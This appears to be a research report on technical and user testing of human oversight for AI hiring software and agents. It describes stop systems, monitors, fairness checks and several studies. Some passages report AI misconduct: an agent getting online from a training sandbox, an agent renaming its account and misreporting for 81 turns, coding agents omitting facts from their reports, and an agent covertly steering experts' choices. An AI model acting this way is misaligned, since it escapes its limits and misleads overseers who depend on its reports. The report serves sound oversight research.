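Even attentive recruiters with enough time and a supportive manager can't oversee software that doesn't give them the information and controls they need. For example, they can't respond to a warning about a garbled transcript if the software never displays it. A provider can find such faults without human participants by testing each function that should help the overseer. These tests cost less than a user study, and the provider can repeat them after every software update. It makes sense to run them first, because a trial with fifty recruiters wastes money if the stop button doesn't work.

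### Confidence scores

Some software attaches a confidence score to each recommendation, and a recruiter who is short of time can use the scores to decide what to check. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the software is right. Of 100 recommendations with a confidence of 90 percent, about 90 should be correct. To test this, the provider takes recommendations with known answers, groups them by confidence and counts the errors in each group. Here is an invented example with 400 recommendations, of which 360 are correct:

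| Confidence | Recommendations | Correct | Share correct | Errors to expect from the score | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 250 | 235 | 94% | 2.5 | 15 |
| 90% | 100 | 85 | 85% | 10 | 15 |
| 60% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 20 | 10 |

The average confidence is 92 percent and the software is right 90 percent of the time, so the averages look fine. But a recruiter who skips the 250 recommendations with the highest confidence leaves 15 errors in place, six times as many as the scores imply. The usual summary measure, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

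$$\text{ECE} = \frac{250 \times 0.05 + 100 \times 0.05 + 50 \times 0.20}{400} \approx 0.07$$

Confidence scores can be well calibrated and still not help the recruiter decide which recommendations to check. The calibration error would be zero, for instance, if the software gave all 400 recommendations a confidence of 90 percent. The provider should therefore also measure how well the scores separate wrong recommendations from correct ones, using the area under the curve, as Dong and colleagues did for their human experts. In the example, a wrong recommendation has lower confidence than a correct one 65 percent of the time, counting ties as half. If all the scores were identical, the figure would be 50 percent.

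The provider should repeat both calculations for separate groups of applicants. A score can be well calibrated overall but far too high for applicants whose interviews had poor audio, who are the ones the recruiter most needs to check. The test also requires known answers, which are easier to get for facts, such as a date of employment, than for predictions of job performance.

### Explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the output. Suppose the software gives 41 points to an applicant with two years of experience and a foreign degree, and cites a lack of experience. A tester changes the experience to ten years, and the score rises to 43. The tester then restores the two years and replaces the foreign degree with a domestic one, and the score rises to 68. The explanation sounded reasonable, but it was not faithful, because the degree affected the score far more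 than experience did.

To measure accuracy, the tester can repeat this with 200 applications, changing one factor at a time, and count how many explanations list the most influential factor first. If 150 do, the explanations are right about the main factor 75 percent of the time. With ten factors, choosing one at random would be right 10 percent of the time.

The results depend on which changes the tester makes. The software's response to an implausible applicant, such as a 22-year-old with ten years of professional experience, may reveal little about how it treats real people. Factors can also work in combination. If the software penalises a career gap only in applicants over 50, removing the gap or making the applicant younger than 50 removes the whole penalty, so neither factor alone explains it. The simple explanations in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were misleading for a similar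 reason.

A provider can avoid some of this uncertainty by building a copy of the software that deducts 20 points for a foreign degree, then counting how many of the affected applicants' explanations mention the degree. If few do, the explanations would probably also miss a real bias of this kind. Faithfulness is worth testing even though explanations don't always help people, because an unfaithful one can lead a careful recruiter to check the wrong part of the application.

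### Alerts

A provider can measure an alert function in the same way as an overseer, by its hit rate and false-alarm rate. Suppose that 2 percent of 10,000 recommendations are wrong, and compare a sensitive setting with a stricter one:

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 90% (180 of 200) | 60% (120 of 200) |
| Correct outputs flagged | 5% (490 of 9,800) | 1% (98 of 9,800) |
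| Total alerts | 670 | 218 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 27% | 55% |
| Time to check them at five minutes each | 56 hours | 18 hours |

The sensitive setting looks better if the provider reports only the errors flagged, but whether it is better in practice depends on whether staff have the 56 hours it requires. Providers should publish results for several settings so that deployers can choose one their staff can keep up with.

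The tests should include errors the system made on its own as well as planted ones, since the automated checks on AI answers from databases caught far fewer natural errors than planted ones. The provider should also check when each alert appears, since a warning is useless once the rejection email has been sent.

Testers can also check what happens when nobody responds to an alert. For example, a provider could design hiring software to hold back any rejection that has an unanswered alert. A tester would trigger an alert on a rejection, leave it unanswered and see whether the rejection goes out.

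### Logs

A log should let someone find out later what happened, so the best way to test it is to try to reconstruct past decisions from it. A tester draws 200 past decisions at random and gives the log to a colleague who had no part in them. The colleague tries to establish what the applicant submitted, which version of the software processed it, which score and alerts the recruiter saw, and what the recruiter did. The colleague then runs the same version on the same application and compares the new score with the logged one. If all 200 attempts succeed, the provider can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1.5 percent of decisions cannot be reconstructed.

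An employer's log should record which model produced each answer, because a different model can give a different answer. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) put the same question to a chatbot running on two language models. The chatbot classified the AI system in question as prohibited with GPT-4o and, correctly, as high-risk with the newer GPT-5. Without a record of the model used, nobody can explain such a reversal afterwards. Many language models also give different answers to the same question on different runs, so the log has to store the original output and not just the means to recreate it.

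Replaying decisions can't reveal events that are missing from the log. To find these, the tester performs a known sequence of actions, such as opening an application, overriding the score, undoing the override and rejecting the applicant, and checks that the log records all four in the right order. A log that keeps only the final state would show that the recruiter agreed with the software, but not that the recruiter had first overridden the score.

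### Override and stop functions

Testing an override means following its effects through the rest of the system. Suppose a tester changes an applicant's score from 41 to 80. The applicant should move up the shortlist, the automatic rejection should not go out, and the score should still be 80 after the nightly update. If the update restores the 41, the override is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, even though the button works.

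For a stop function, the tester also measures how long stopping takes. OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system for stopping AI models in the company's research, which halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Because this requirement sets a specific time limit, anyone with access to the system can check whether it is met.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the system works. Monitoring models examine what another model is doing and can pause its job, depending on the risk. To pause it, they send the job's identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The next time the job requests output from its model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission, finds that it has been withdrawn, and refuses the request. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because a cache briefly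 holds earlier permissions.

Since 35 seconds is an upper limit, a system can exceed it on some stops even if its average stopping time is shorter. Testers should therefore report the slowest result and include stops made while the system is busy. By the same arithmetic as for planted errors, if 59 test stops all meet the limit, testers can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of stops take too long under the conditions of the test.

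The limit also covers only the last step. A person or monitoring software first has to notice the problem and decide to stop the job. OpenAI needed 2.5 hours to stop an agent that had got online from a training sandbox (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). If noticing the problem takes two hours, cutting the final step from 35 seconds to five barely shortens the total time. A provider should therefore measure the time from the first sign of trouble until the job stops.

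Tests can also check whether the system stops in a safe state. Control Room refuses all requests if it breaks down or if someone switches it off or tampers with it. Testers can check such a safeguard by switching off the control system and seeing whether the models stop too. Refusing everything suits a research laboratory, where a halted experiment can wait, but it could be dangerous for software that monitors intensive care patients. The provider therefore has to decide what counts as safe for each use before testing for it.

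Stopping a model's output doesn't undo the effects it has already had. If a recruiter halts the ranking software after it has sent 150 rejections, the tester should check that no more go out, that the recruiter can see who received one, and that restarting the software doesn't send the same rejections again.

### Searching for unequal treatment

The tests described so far require somebody to know which outputs are wrong. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (Biewer, Baum and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that instead looks for inconsistency, meaning similar inputs that produce dissimilar outputs. The method treats the software as a black box, so testers need to be able to submit inputs and see the outputs, but they don't need access to the code.

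The diesel emissions scandal was possible because regulators tested cars with a single, precisely defined driving cycle. Manufacturers could write software that recognised the test and cleaned the exhaust properly only then. Biewer and colleagues call hidden functions that work against the user "software doping". They propose also testing driving patterns that deviate slightly from the official one, and requiring emissions to stay close to those in the official test. AI testers have a related problem, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

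Baum, Biewer and colleagues, in *Taming the AI Monster*, describe how the method applies to software that evaluates people. The user first has to define three things: a distance between two applicants (d_In), a distance between two scores (d_Out), and a function f that sets how far apart two scores may be for applicants at a given distance. The software P is individually fair to a set of real applicants I if

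$$d_{\text{Out}}\big(P(i),\,P(i')\big) \;\leq\; f\big(d_{\text{In}}(i,\,i')\big)$$

for every real applicant i in I and every possible applicant i′. The possible applicants include invented ones. An applicant whom the software treats unfairly can't count on someone with just the right characteristics to prove it having applied for the same job.

An older definition by Dwork and colleagues used a constant multiple of the distance instead of f, which is often too rigid. Suppose scores may differ by up to 7 points between applicants who are one step apart. A constant multiple of 7 would allow a difference of 70 points between applicants ten steps apart. With f(d) = 5 + 2d, the limit is also 7 points at one step but only 25 at ten.

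Checking every possible applicant would take far too long, so the method searches for the worst case. It gives each pair a fairness score, which is the permitted difference minus the actual one:

$$F(i,\,i') = f\big(d_{\text{In}}(i,\,i')\big) - d_{\text{Out}}\big(P(i),\,P(i')\big)$$

A negative score means that the software has broken the rule. For a single applicant, the search runs as follows:

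1. Start with a synthetic applicant identical to the real one.
2. Propose a new synthetic applicant, for example by altering a grade, and run the software on it.
3. Calculate the fairness score, and remember the pair if its score is the lowest so far.
4. Continue from the new synthetic applicant if its fairness score is lower than the current one's. If the score is higher by an amount Δ, continue from it only with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta}$, where β is a setting that the user chooses.
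5. Repeat until time runs out, then report the lowest score and the synthetic applicant who produced it.

The fourth step sometimes accepts a worse candidate so that the search doesn't get stuck. With β set to 0.1, it has about a 61 percent chance of accepting a candidate whose fairness score is 5 points higher.

When the search runs on each new applicant as the software scores them, it becomes a runtime monitor, which gives the overseer a fairness score and the synthetic counterpart along with the software's output. Suppose an applicant scores 41 and a counterpart one step away scores 63, where the permitted difference is 7 points. The actual difference is 22 points, so the fairness score is 7 − 22 = −15. To make cases comparable, the monitor divides this score by the permitted difference. The result is about −2.1, which means that the actual difference is about 3.1 times the limit.

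Baum and colleagues illustrate the monitor with an invented university that scores applicants to a doctoral programme on the rank of their last university, their grades and a test. An employee, Unica, rejects everyone below a certain score unless she finds a problem with their score. The monitor gives negative fairness scores to three of the 4,096 applicants.

Alexa scored too low to proceed. Her synthetic counterpart differs only in having attended the university ranked just below hers, but he scored high enough. Unica investigates and finds that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, while most at the other are not. John received an average score and his counterpart a much lower one. Because John has poor grades and got 13 percent on the test, Unica concludes that the software overrated him and rejects him. Eugene received a top score and his counterpart an average one,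 but Eugene would have proceeded with either score, so his outcome doesn't change.

The three cases show why the monitor can't replace Unica. It detects that two scores don't fit together, but not which one is wrong or whether the difference is justified. Without the monitor, however, Unica would have to find these three cases among 4,096 applicants, and nothing in Alexa's own file would show that a slightly lower-ranked university would have earned her a better score.

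Much depends on how distance is defined, and Baum and colleagues describe choosing suitable definitions as an open research problem. If the user decides that a foreign degree is very different from a domestic one, the software can deduct 20 points from everyone with a foreign degree without breaking the rule. The method is also not designed to detect unfairness between groups, or unfairness that comes from the input data or the overseer.

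A distance is manageable to define for three numbers but much harder for a CV or a recorded interview. But some differences clearly shouldn't matter, such as which language model wrote an application. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) cites a study by Xu and colleagues of 2,245 profiles in 24 occupations, which found that language models favour applications written by a model from their own family. A tester could have several models rewrite the same application without changing any facts, set the distance between the versions to zero, and measure how much the scores differ.

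A negative score proves a violation of the chosen rule. If the monitor finds no negative score, there may still be a violation, because the search may have run out of time. Baum and colleagues warn that overseers could mistake the lack of a negative score for proof that the system is fair and trust it too much. The search can also be slow, since testing 1,000 synthetic applicants for each real one would require the university to run its software about 4.1 million times. A provider can test whether the search is thorough enough by planting an unfair rule in a copy of the software and counting how many of the affected applicants the monitor flags in the time available.

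Baum and colleagues argue that the law requires technical measures like this monitor if nothing else can ensure effective oversight. The strength of that argument depends on the evidence that the monitor makes oversight effective. They expect the monitor to help people notice problems and judge when to trust the system, but say that this still requires a suitable interface and tests with users.

### Benchmarks derived from the AI Act

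A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models. COMPL-AI, an academic project from 2024, links requirements of the AI Act to technical properties of language models, tests each property with benchmarks, and reports the results as a score for the requirement. For Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, it reports, for example, how well a model resists cyberattacks. Tao and colleagues consider such a score easier to inspect than one based on a company's answers about itself, because others can examine the results behind it.

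COMPL-AI also covers Article 14, but benchmarks are poorly suited to testing human oversight. A benchmark runs the model without an overseer, so it can measure at most a precondition for oversight. It also tests only the model, not the product built on it. If two providers built hiring software on the same language model, one with a clear override control and one with none, the model would score the same for both products.

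Later projects use AI to judge compliance. AIReg-Bench tests whether language models can assess compliance with the AI Act from excerpts of technical documentation. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) presents a tool that uses a language model to compare a description of an AI system with five sets of rules, including the AI Act. This takes under two minutes and costs about $3. The tool's ratings had a correlation with human experts' ratings of 0.63 for how seriously a system violates a rule and 0.76 for whether a rule is relevant at all, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

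These correlations are high enough for a first review, and few small companies can afford a team of lawyers. But the tool assesses only a description of the system. If the documentation describes a stop button that doesn't work, the tool and the experts could still agree perfectly on a high rating.

Dussert's tool, GovLLM, assesses a system's outputs while the system is in use. Several small language models score each output on criteria such as transparency and data protection. If their scores differ by more than a set amount, the tool refers the output to a person. The tool is meant to catch systems that were compliant at launch but behave differently as people use them in new ways.

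So far the judges aren't good enough for this. On 49 cases with known answers, their agreement with those answers ranged from 51.5 to 69.1 percent, depending on the model. The judges answer yes-or-no checklists, so random guessing would produce about 50 percent. Changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points. Dussert chose small models so that organisations can run them on their own computers, and larger ones might do better. The rule about disagreement is also untested, and it would miss cases where all the judges make the same mistake, because they would agree and no person would get an alert.

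### What compliance checkers check

Companies that want a quick answer can use free online tools offered as compliance checks for the AI Act. Tao and colleagues found 45 of these tools and studied 12 in detail. Of those 12, eight are questionnaires, two are chatbots, and two, including COMPL-AI, analyse technical material.

They wrote six scenarios, each falling under a different part of the Act. The scenarios included emotion recognition at work (prohibited), software that screens CVs (high-risk) and a spam filter (minimal risk). They entered all six into each of the eight questionnaires and compared the 48 resulting reports. They also recorded which of 18 articles of the Act each of the 12 tools covers.

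| Type of tool | Number of tools | Cover prohibited and high-risk classification | Cover human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Chatbot | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Technical analysis | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A hiring software provider that used one of the eight questionnaires would probably learn that its product is high-risk, but seven of them don't cover Article 14. Many of the tools only set out to classify risk, so this omission isn't necessarily a defect, but it becomes one if the provider takes the questionnaire's report as evidence of compliance.

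Tao and colleagues found large differences between the tools' reports. The average report was 46 words long for one questionnaire and 1,023 for another. Only four of the eight questionnaires produced reports that identified whether the user was a provider, a deployer or something else, although the Act gives them different duties. In the CV-screening scenario, between 20 and 80 percent of a report's sentences contained words such as "may" or "likely", depending on the tool. The study didn't calculate how often the tools reached the same conclusion, and it gives no overall accuracy rate because it didn't establish a definitive right answer for every output.

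One questionnaire classified any system with real-time biometric identification as prohibited, while another asked specifically about remote identification in public places for law enforcement, which is closer to what the Act bans. The two questionnaires could therefore classify the same system differently. In another test, a chatbot changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. The new answer was right, but the chatbot might also abandon a correct answer if a provider objected.

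None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. Most of the employers in the ICO's inquiry believed that their software only supported human decisions, and they would presumably have said the same on a questionnaire. Tao and colleagues recommend using the tools for initial orientation, not as evidence of compliance.

### When a system passes every test

Suppose an employer uses hiring software with calibrated confidence scores, faithful explanations, complete logs and a stop button that works in two seconds. Its alerts flag 90 percent of errors and only 5 percent of correct recommendations. The software handles 10,000 applications a week, and one recruiter oversees it. As the table of alert settings shows, checking the alerts alone would take 56 hours a week, so the recruiter would have to skip some or rush through all of them. About three quarters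 of the alerts would be false.

More staff would solve that problem but not others. The alerts might appear in a corner of the screen that recruiters rarely look at. The explanations might be accurate but list thirty factors under names that only the developers understand. Gaube and colleagues describe several preconditions for oversight. A technical test can establish that the information is available and that the controls work, but not that the recruiter will notice the information, interpret it correctly and be willing to act on it.

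A provider can still predict some of these failures without recruiting anyone. It can multiply the expected number of alerts by the time each one takes to get the minimum workload, and state this figure in the instructions so that deployers know how many overseers they need. If no deployer could realistically employ that many, a trial with users isn't worth running until the provider changes the design.

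## Testing the oversight of AI agents

The hiring software in the earlier examples produces one recommendation per applicant, and the recruiter can accept or reject each one. An AI agent plans a task and carries it out in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a database or an email account. If an employer asked an agent to fill a vacancy, it could read 400 applications, look up the applicants' universities, draw up a shortlist, book interviews and send the rejections before the recruiter looked at anything.

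Suppose that at step 7 of 40 the agent fails to find a foreign university in its database and sets aside everyone who studied there. It may carry out every later step correctly, and a recruiter who checks the shortlist will find nothing wrong with the people on it, because the mistake was to leave others out. A test therefore has to cover all the agent's steps. It should record whether the recruiter discovers the mistake, at which step, and what the agent has already done by then that can't be undone.

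### How errors travel through a run

The more steps an agent takes, the more likely it is to make at least one error. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, about 33 percent of its 40-step runs will contain an error (1 − 0.99⁴⁰).

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18 percent of the way through the run, and the median delay before a visible symptom was 67 percent of the run. In 72 percent of the runs, a message or observation contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88 percent of those runs no agent acted on it. An overseer who read the log could often have found this evidence, but a problem was flagged in only 31 percent of the runs.

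In one run, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Anyone who read only these reports would have learned just that the agent was waiting, although the account still had its new name at the end of the run.

Returning an agent to an earlier point doesn't always help. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Wang and colleagues also cite research in which restored agents repeated actions they had already completed, including payments.

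All 95 runs had failed, so they can't show how often agents go wrong. An AI model annotated the runs and rated its confidence as high for only 38 of them. But the broad pattern matters for the recruiter, because a 40-step run with the median proportions would go wrong at about step 7 and the error would become visible at about step 34. If the rejections go out at step 30, a recruiter who waits until something looks odd is too late to stop them, even if the stop button passes every technical test.

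The overseer of an agent also decides when to look, which splits the hit rate in two:

$$\text{errors stopped} = \text{share looked at in time} \times \text{share caught when looked at}$$

If a recruiter checks half of an AI agent's faulty runs in time and catches 60 percent of the errors in them, the recruiter stops 30 percent of all errors. An experiment that shows participants every run would give a result of 60 percent, because it measures only how often they catch errors in the runs they see.

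Many overseers read the agent's own summary instead of the log. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compares what coding agents did with what they reported, and classifies 241 of 286 omissions as ones a reader could not have inferred. It also describes a test of whether an omission matters. A reader gives the agent its next instruction after seeing the report alone, the report plus the missing fact, or the report plus a fact the reader already had. The third version shows how much the instruction changes just because the text is different. The reader is simulated, and a changed instruction isn't necessarily a better one, but a provider could run the same comparison with real recruiters.

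### How developers oversee their agents

Most of the evidence on agents comes from programming, which accounts for nearly half of all the actions that agents take with tools through Anthropic's public interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use agents at work, 12 of them daily. They found at least four kinds of oversight work:

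- **A priori control:** configuring the agent before giving it a task.
- **Co-planning:** working out with the agent how it will do the task.
- **Real-time monitoring:** following the agent's work and responding while it runs.
- **Post hoc review:** checking the result afterwards.

A test that counts caught errors does not measure the first two. A recruiter who never gives the agent access to the email account has prevented 150 wrong rejections without noticing any mistakes. To measure this, a researcher could let participants configure the agent, then record both the errors they spotted and the harm at the end of the run.

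The developers had trouble reviewing code that an agent had written, and one of their shortcuts was to treat passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Such a shortcut may be sensible for a small change that is easy to reverse. It is riskier when the agent also wrote the tests, since the same misunderstanding can affect both the code and the tests.

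Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience. The researchers deliberately chose heavy users. They expect less experienced people to struggle more, which is plausible but can't be confirmed with this sample. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) goes beyond interviews. Its researchers watched 19 experienced developers supervise their usual agents on their own tasks, then asked them to draw their workflow as a diagram. Comparing the diagram with the observed session can reveal checks that a developer includes in the diagram but skips in practice.

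### Defects that pass the tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied what happens when code passes its automatic checks but is wrong. Each of the 36 participants knew at least the basics of the programming language Python and used a coding agent to do six short tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained a defect that made the checks fail, and in two it contained a silent defect, a planted error that the checks didn't reveal. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

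One task was to calculate a member's running balance, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed the error, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not have.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed. Halfway through, the researchers showed them their results, but average confidence on these tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

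The study's most useful contribution is to show where the checking broke down:

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Made at least one check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop is between the second and third rows, where participants reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. A log that counted checks would have recorded extra checking in 92 percent of cases. In five cases the participant produced the decisive evidence but misread it, which probably needs a different remedy.

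Dissanayake and colleagues also looked for signs of poor oversight as it happens. Eye movements and heart rate were not reliable signs. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, but part of that difference may be time spent repairing the code once they knew of the defect. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings. A provider therefore cannot offer users' confidence as evidence of effective oversight, and would need a good reason to rely on a sensor.

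The 39 percent success rate applies only to these defects. Success ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another. It rose with skill, from 17 percent among the six beginners to 57 percent among the seven advanced programmers, while experience with agents made no measurable difference. The tasks were short and had no real consequences, and one participant said they would have checked more on a serious task. The study does not report a false-alarm rate, so readers cannot calculate d′ or tell how often participants spoiled correct code.

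### Influence where no answer is wrong

An agent also makes choices that have no right answer. In hiring, it might give more weight to work experience or to test results, and a competent recruiter could defend either. There is no error to catch, so a hit rate has no meaning. But if the agent always prefers experience and the recruiter always goes along, the recruiter isn't making that decision, even though the employer thinks they are.

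Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, measured this kind of influence in a randomised trial that their company published in October 2026. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to assess an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it. All of them knew the methods for estimating cause and effect. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions they faced:

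| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Adjusted levels | Changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Farms covered | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |
| Recommendation | End the programme | Expand it |

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips.

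The coin flip makes influence measurable without anyone having to decide which option is better. Let *a* be the share of analysts who choose the first option when their agent favours it, and *b* the share who choose it when their agent favours the second. An agent with no influence gives *a* = *b*, even if nearly everyone prefers the first option anyway. With equal groups,

$$\text{share who follow the agent} = \frac{a + (1-b)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}$$

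If the agent had no influence, 50 percent would therefore follow it. On the four analytical decisions, 86 percent did, which corresponds to a difference of 72 percentage points between *a* and *b*.

The effect on the fifth decision, the recommendation itself, was only 17 points, and chance could explain it (p = 0.069). However, in an unplanned analysis, the agent's four assigned preferences alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. Whoever chooses the method therefore has some influence over the conclusion. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that people typically made most decisions about what to do and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. That division is less clear here, because how to weight the farms seems to be a question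 of execution but can help decide whether the programme survives.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade-press article, reports that in 77 percent of the decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39 percent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even analysts who had already chosen a side switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed.

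Afterwards, 52 percent of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their decisions correctly. But 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent. Those who had followed the agent every time were as confident as everyone else. An auditor who read their reports or interviewed them would have found well-argued decisions by experts who felt responsible for them.

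That feeling may have been right, because a person can hear a good argument, agree with it and rightly regard the conclusion as their own. Herdağdelen and colleagues can't say how many analysts were persuaded and how many just went along. The 86 percent isn't an error rate, because either option was defensible. An agent can also take over judgement calls while reducing technical mistakes, and this one may have improved the work. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, 6 percent of the analyses done with AI had serious flaws, compared with 55 percent in a small group that worked without it.

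Most of the trial's limits affect how far the figure applies elsewhere. The researchers instructed the agent to argue for one side and tested only one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but not the subject, and almost a third had no more than two years' experience in analysis. People who know their field well might be much less likely to follow an agent that presents both sides. Another limit is that the researchers registered their plan after the first 17 participants had started.

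Ordinary agents also have preferences. KIberblick reports that an agent without special instructions chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. The coin flips in the trial pushed different analysts in different directions, but a widely used agent with a fixed preference would push them all the same way. Comparing several employers' decisions wouldn't reveal that preference, because the decisions would agree.

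A provider of a hiring agent could use the same design with copies of vacancies that employers have already filled. It would randomly assign the agent to favour either experience or test results, then count how often recruiters follow its preference. It should also check whether the preference changes who reaches the shortlist. If favouring experience halves the number of shortlisted applicants with foreign degrees, the choice is no longer harmless, even if both options looked defensible.

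### How often people approve or interrupt

In February 2026, Anthropic published usage data from millions of interactions. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a blog post about the study, reports that 80 percent of tool calls (single actions such as editing a file) had some safeguard and 73 percent had some form of human involvement. The 73 percent figure doesn't measure whether people read what they approved.

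Interruption rates are as ambiguous a measure of oversight as override rates. According to Blockchain News, 32 percent of people's interruptions of Claude were to supply missing technical context, and 17 percent were because it was slow or doing too much. Those two reasons account for about half of the interruptions, and neither requires the person to have noticed an error. A low interruption rate could mean that the agent works well, that the person planned the task carefully, or that the person isn't watching.

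On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it. The most common reason, in 35 percent of its pauses, was to offer a choice between approaches. Such pauses bring a person back while a decision is still open, which helps with the problem of looking too late. They work only if the agent identifies which decisions matter, and in the example of the missing university it may have had no reason to stop.

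A deployer could test whether oversight works by planting a silent error in a small share of runs on closed vacancies and recording whether the recruiter opened the log, interrupted the run or approved it. The usage data would then show how often recruiters approve faulty runs.

### How much review a system needs

An employer that can't check everything needs to know how much checking is enough. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, present a method for answering this. Instead of scoring an agent alone, it scores the agent together with an oversight policy, meaning a rule for which cases go to a person. It has three stages:

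1. Run the agent on representative cases and record which ones it handles successfully. The tester defines success in advance and can include how the agent reached its answer.
2. Among the possible policies, find the cheapest one that reaches the required reliability.
3. Freeze that policy and test it on new cases. The system qualifies only if the results support the target statistically.

Chatrath and colleagues tried the method on 750 clinical audits with 16 systems. In each case, an agent searched a patient's record to answer a question such as whether the patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated how confident it was. Some verdicts would go straight through and others to a clinician. The target was 76 percent. For every 1,000 cases, two of the systems compare as follows:

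| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without review | 728 | 725 |
| Cases for a clinician to review | 392 | 296 |
| Review time at ten minutes per case | 65 hours | 49 hours |

The first system needs about a third more review, although an ordinary benchmark would rate the two as equal because they are 0.3 percentage points apart. This is probably because Sonnet 5's wrong verdicts are easier to pick out, so more of a clinician's time goes to cases that need it.

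The amount of review is surprisingly large. A clinician who reviewed random cases and corrected every error would have to see only about 12 percent of GPT-5.4's cases to raise it from 72.8 to 76 percent (3.2 / 27.2 ≈ 0.12). The statistical test explains part of the difference, since a system must beat the target by a margin to pass. Mistakes by the reviewer would also increase the amount of review needed.

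Those mistakes are the method's weak point as a test of human oversight, because the tester assumes the reviewers' error rates. Suppose that Sonnet 5's 296 reviewed cases contain 150 of its 275 errors. If the reviewers perform like the EduPanel experts, they catch 44 percent of errors and wrongly overturn 10 percent of correct verdicts. The system then gets 776 of 1,000 cases right and passes, ignoring the margin. If they catch only 20 percent of errors, with the same rate of wrong overturns, it gets 740 right and fails. To break even, they need to catch about 33 percent. A provider should therefore measure its reviewers' actual rates first and use those in the calculation.

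If a person only accepts or rejects an AI agent's finished result, the tester can try out hundreds of oversight policies on saved runs. But when the person can step in partway through, everything after that point changes, so the tester has to run the agent again or simulate what would have happened. Policies that let people intervene before an irreversible step take the most work to test, and they are often the most important.

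The method does not establish that 76 percent accuracy is good enough. Almost a quarter of the audits are wrong, which may be tolerable for a retrospective review of records but hardly for sending rejections.

### Does agent design wear down oversight?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the current design of agents gradually weakens human oversight. This implies that the same people would oversee agents better if the agents were designed differently, and that their oversight gets worse as they use the current ones.

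In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. A single success may have been enough to make them less watchful, though the second figure comes from only six people. In interviews before the experiment, one of 12 regular users of AI described handing over the work once the system had proved itself, and another felt that their programming skills were "getting rusty". In the Anthropic trial, the agent usually gave its opinion first and argued for only one side, which is a feature that designers control.

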